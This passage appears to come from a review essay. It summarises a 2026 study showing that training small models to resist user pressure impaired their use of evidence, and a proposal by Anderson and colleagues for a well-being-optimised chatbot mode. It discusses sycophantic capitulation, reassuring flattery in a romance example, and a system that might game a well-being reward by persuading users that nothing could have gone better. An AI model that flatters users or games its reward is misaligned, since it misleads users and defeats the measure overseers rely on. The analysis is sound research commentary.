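Developers can train a model to stand by its answers when users object, instead of changing the reward, but users are sometimes right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters responded when the user was wrong and when the model itself was wrong. If a model's first answer was correct, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one.

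Llama-3.1-8B initially gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over four datasets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the evidence. Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train it to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Questions about | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected when the user states the same evidence |
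|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Lesser-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Claims to verify | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The training made the model more stubborn on two of the datasets, but on the second dataset the model improved both at not giving in and at using evidence. Three of the models gave in less often on every dataset, 12 combinations of model and dataset in all, but in nine of these the model became worse at using at least one form of evidence. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before the training and did so more often afterward.

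Training on both skills together helped, but in seven of 16 combinations they still did not improve together. Ma and colleagues found a possible reason inside the models. On the questions about misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most strongly linked to one behaviour were also among the 50 most strongly linked to the other. When they adjusted the models' internal activity in ways meant to separate the two behaviours, the number of settings that improved the use of evidence without making the models yield more rose from five to ten, out of 36.

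The last column of the table matters most for personal advice, where the user is usually the only source of new facts. If she objects to the advice to wait by saying that her sister has been crying all day, a good chatbot should reconsider. One trained to resist objections might treat this as pressure. A test that counts only how often a model changes its answer wouldn't detect this problem. The study used fairly small models and evidence that was always right, so it doesn't show how larger models handle a mixture of true and false claims.

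### Optimising for well-being

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summaries. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks through problems with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

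In one example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is harmless by itself, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to reward something better, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, such as less regret or greater clarity. They also recommend optional follow-ups days or weeks later, at first only for evaluation. They report no trial of the mode they propose.

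One objection is that well-being is too hard to measure. Follow-up answers are sparse and possibly biased, and collecting them can intrude on people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which may also have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody checks. That is a good reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show that a well-being score would be a safe reward. A person's satisfaction with life depends on far more than a few conversations, so it would be very difficult to attribute a change to a particular reply. A system could also learn to lower reported regret by persuading people that things could not have gone better.

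The other main objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues rely on the user's choice of mode and her right to overrule the chatbot, but they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Letting her state her own goals helps more, because the chatbot can then hold her to those instead of the developer's. But the choice of measure can still reintroduce the developer's values. The PERMA Profiler, one of the questionnaires they suggest, includes relationships among the elements of a good life. If a company used its score as a reward, a chatbot might learn to encourage reconciliation even for a user who has good reasons to keep her distance from her sister. Relying on users to opt in is also a limitation, because those who keep asking for reassurance may be the least likely to choose a coach.
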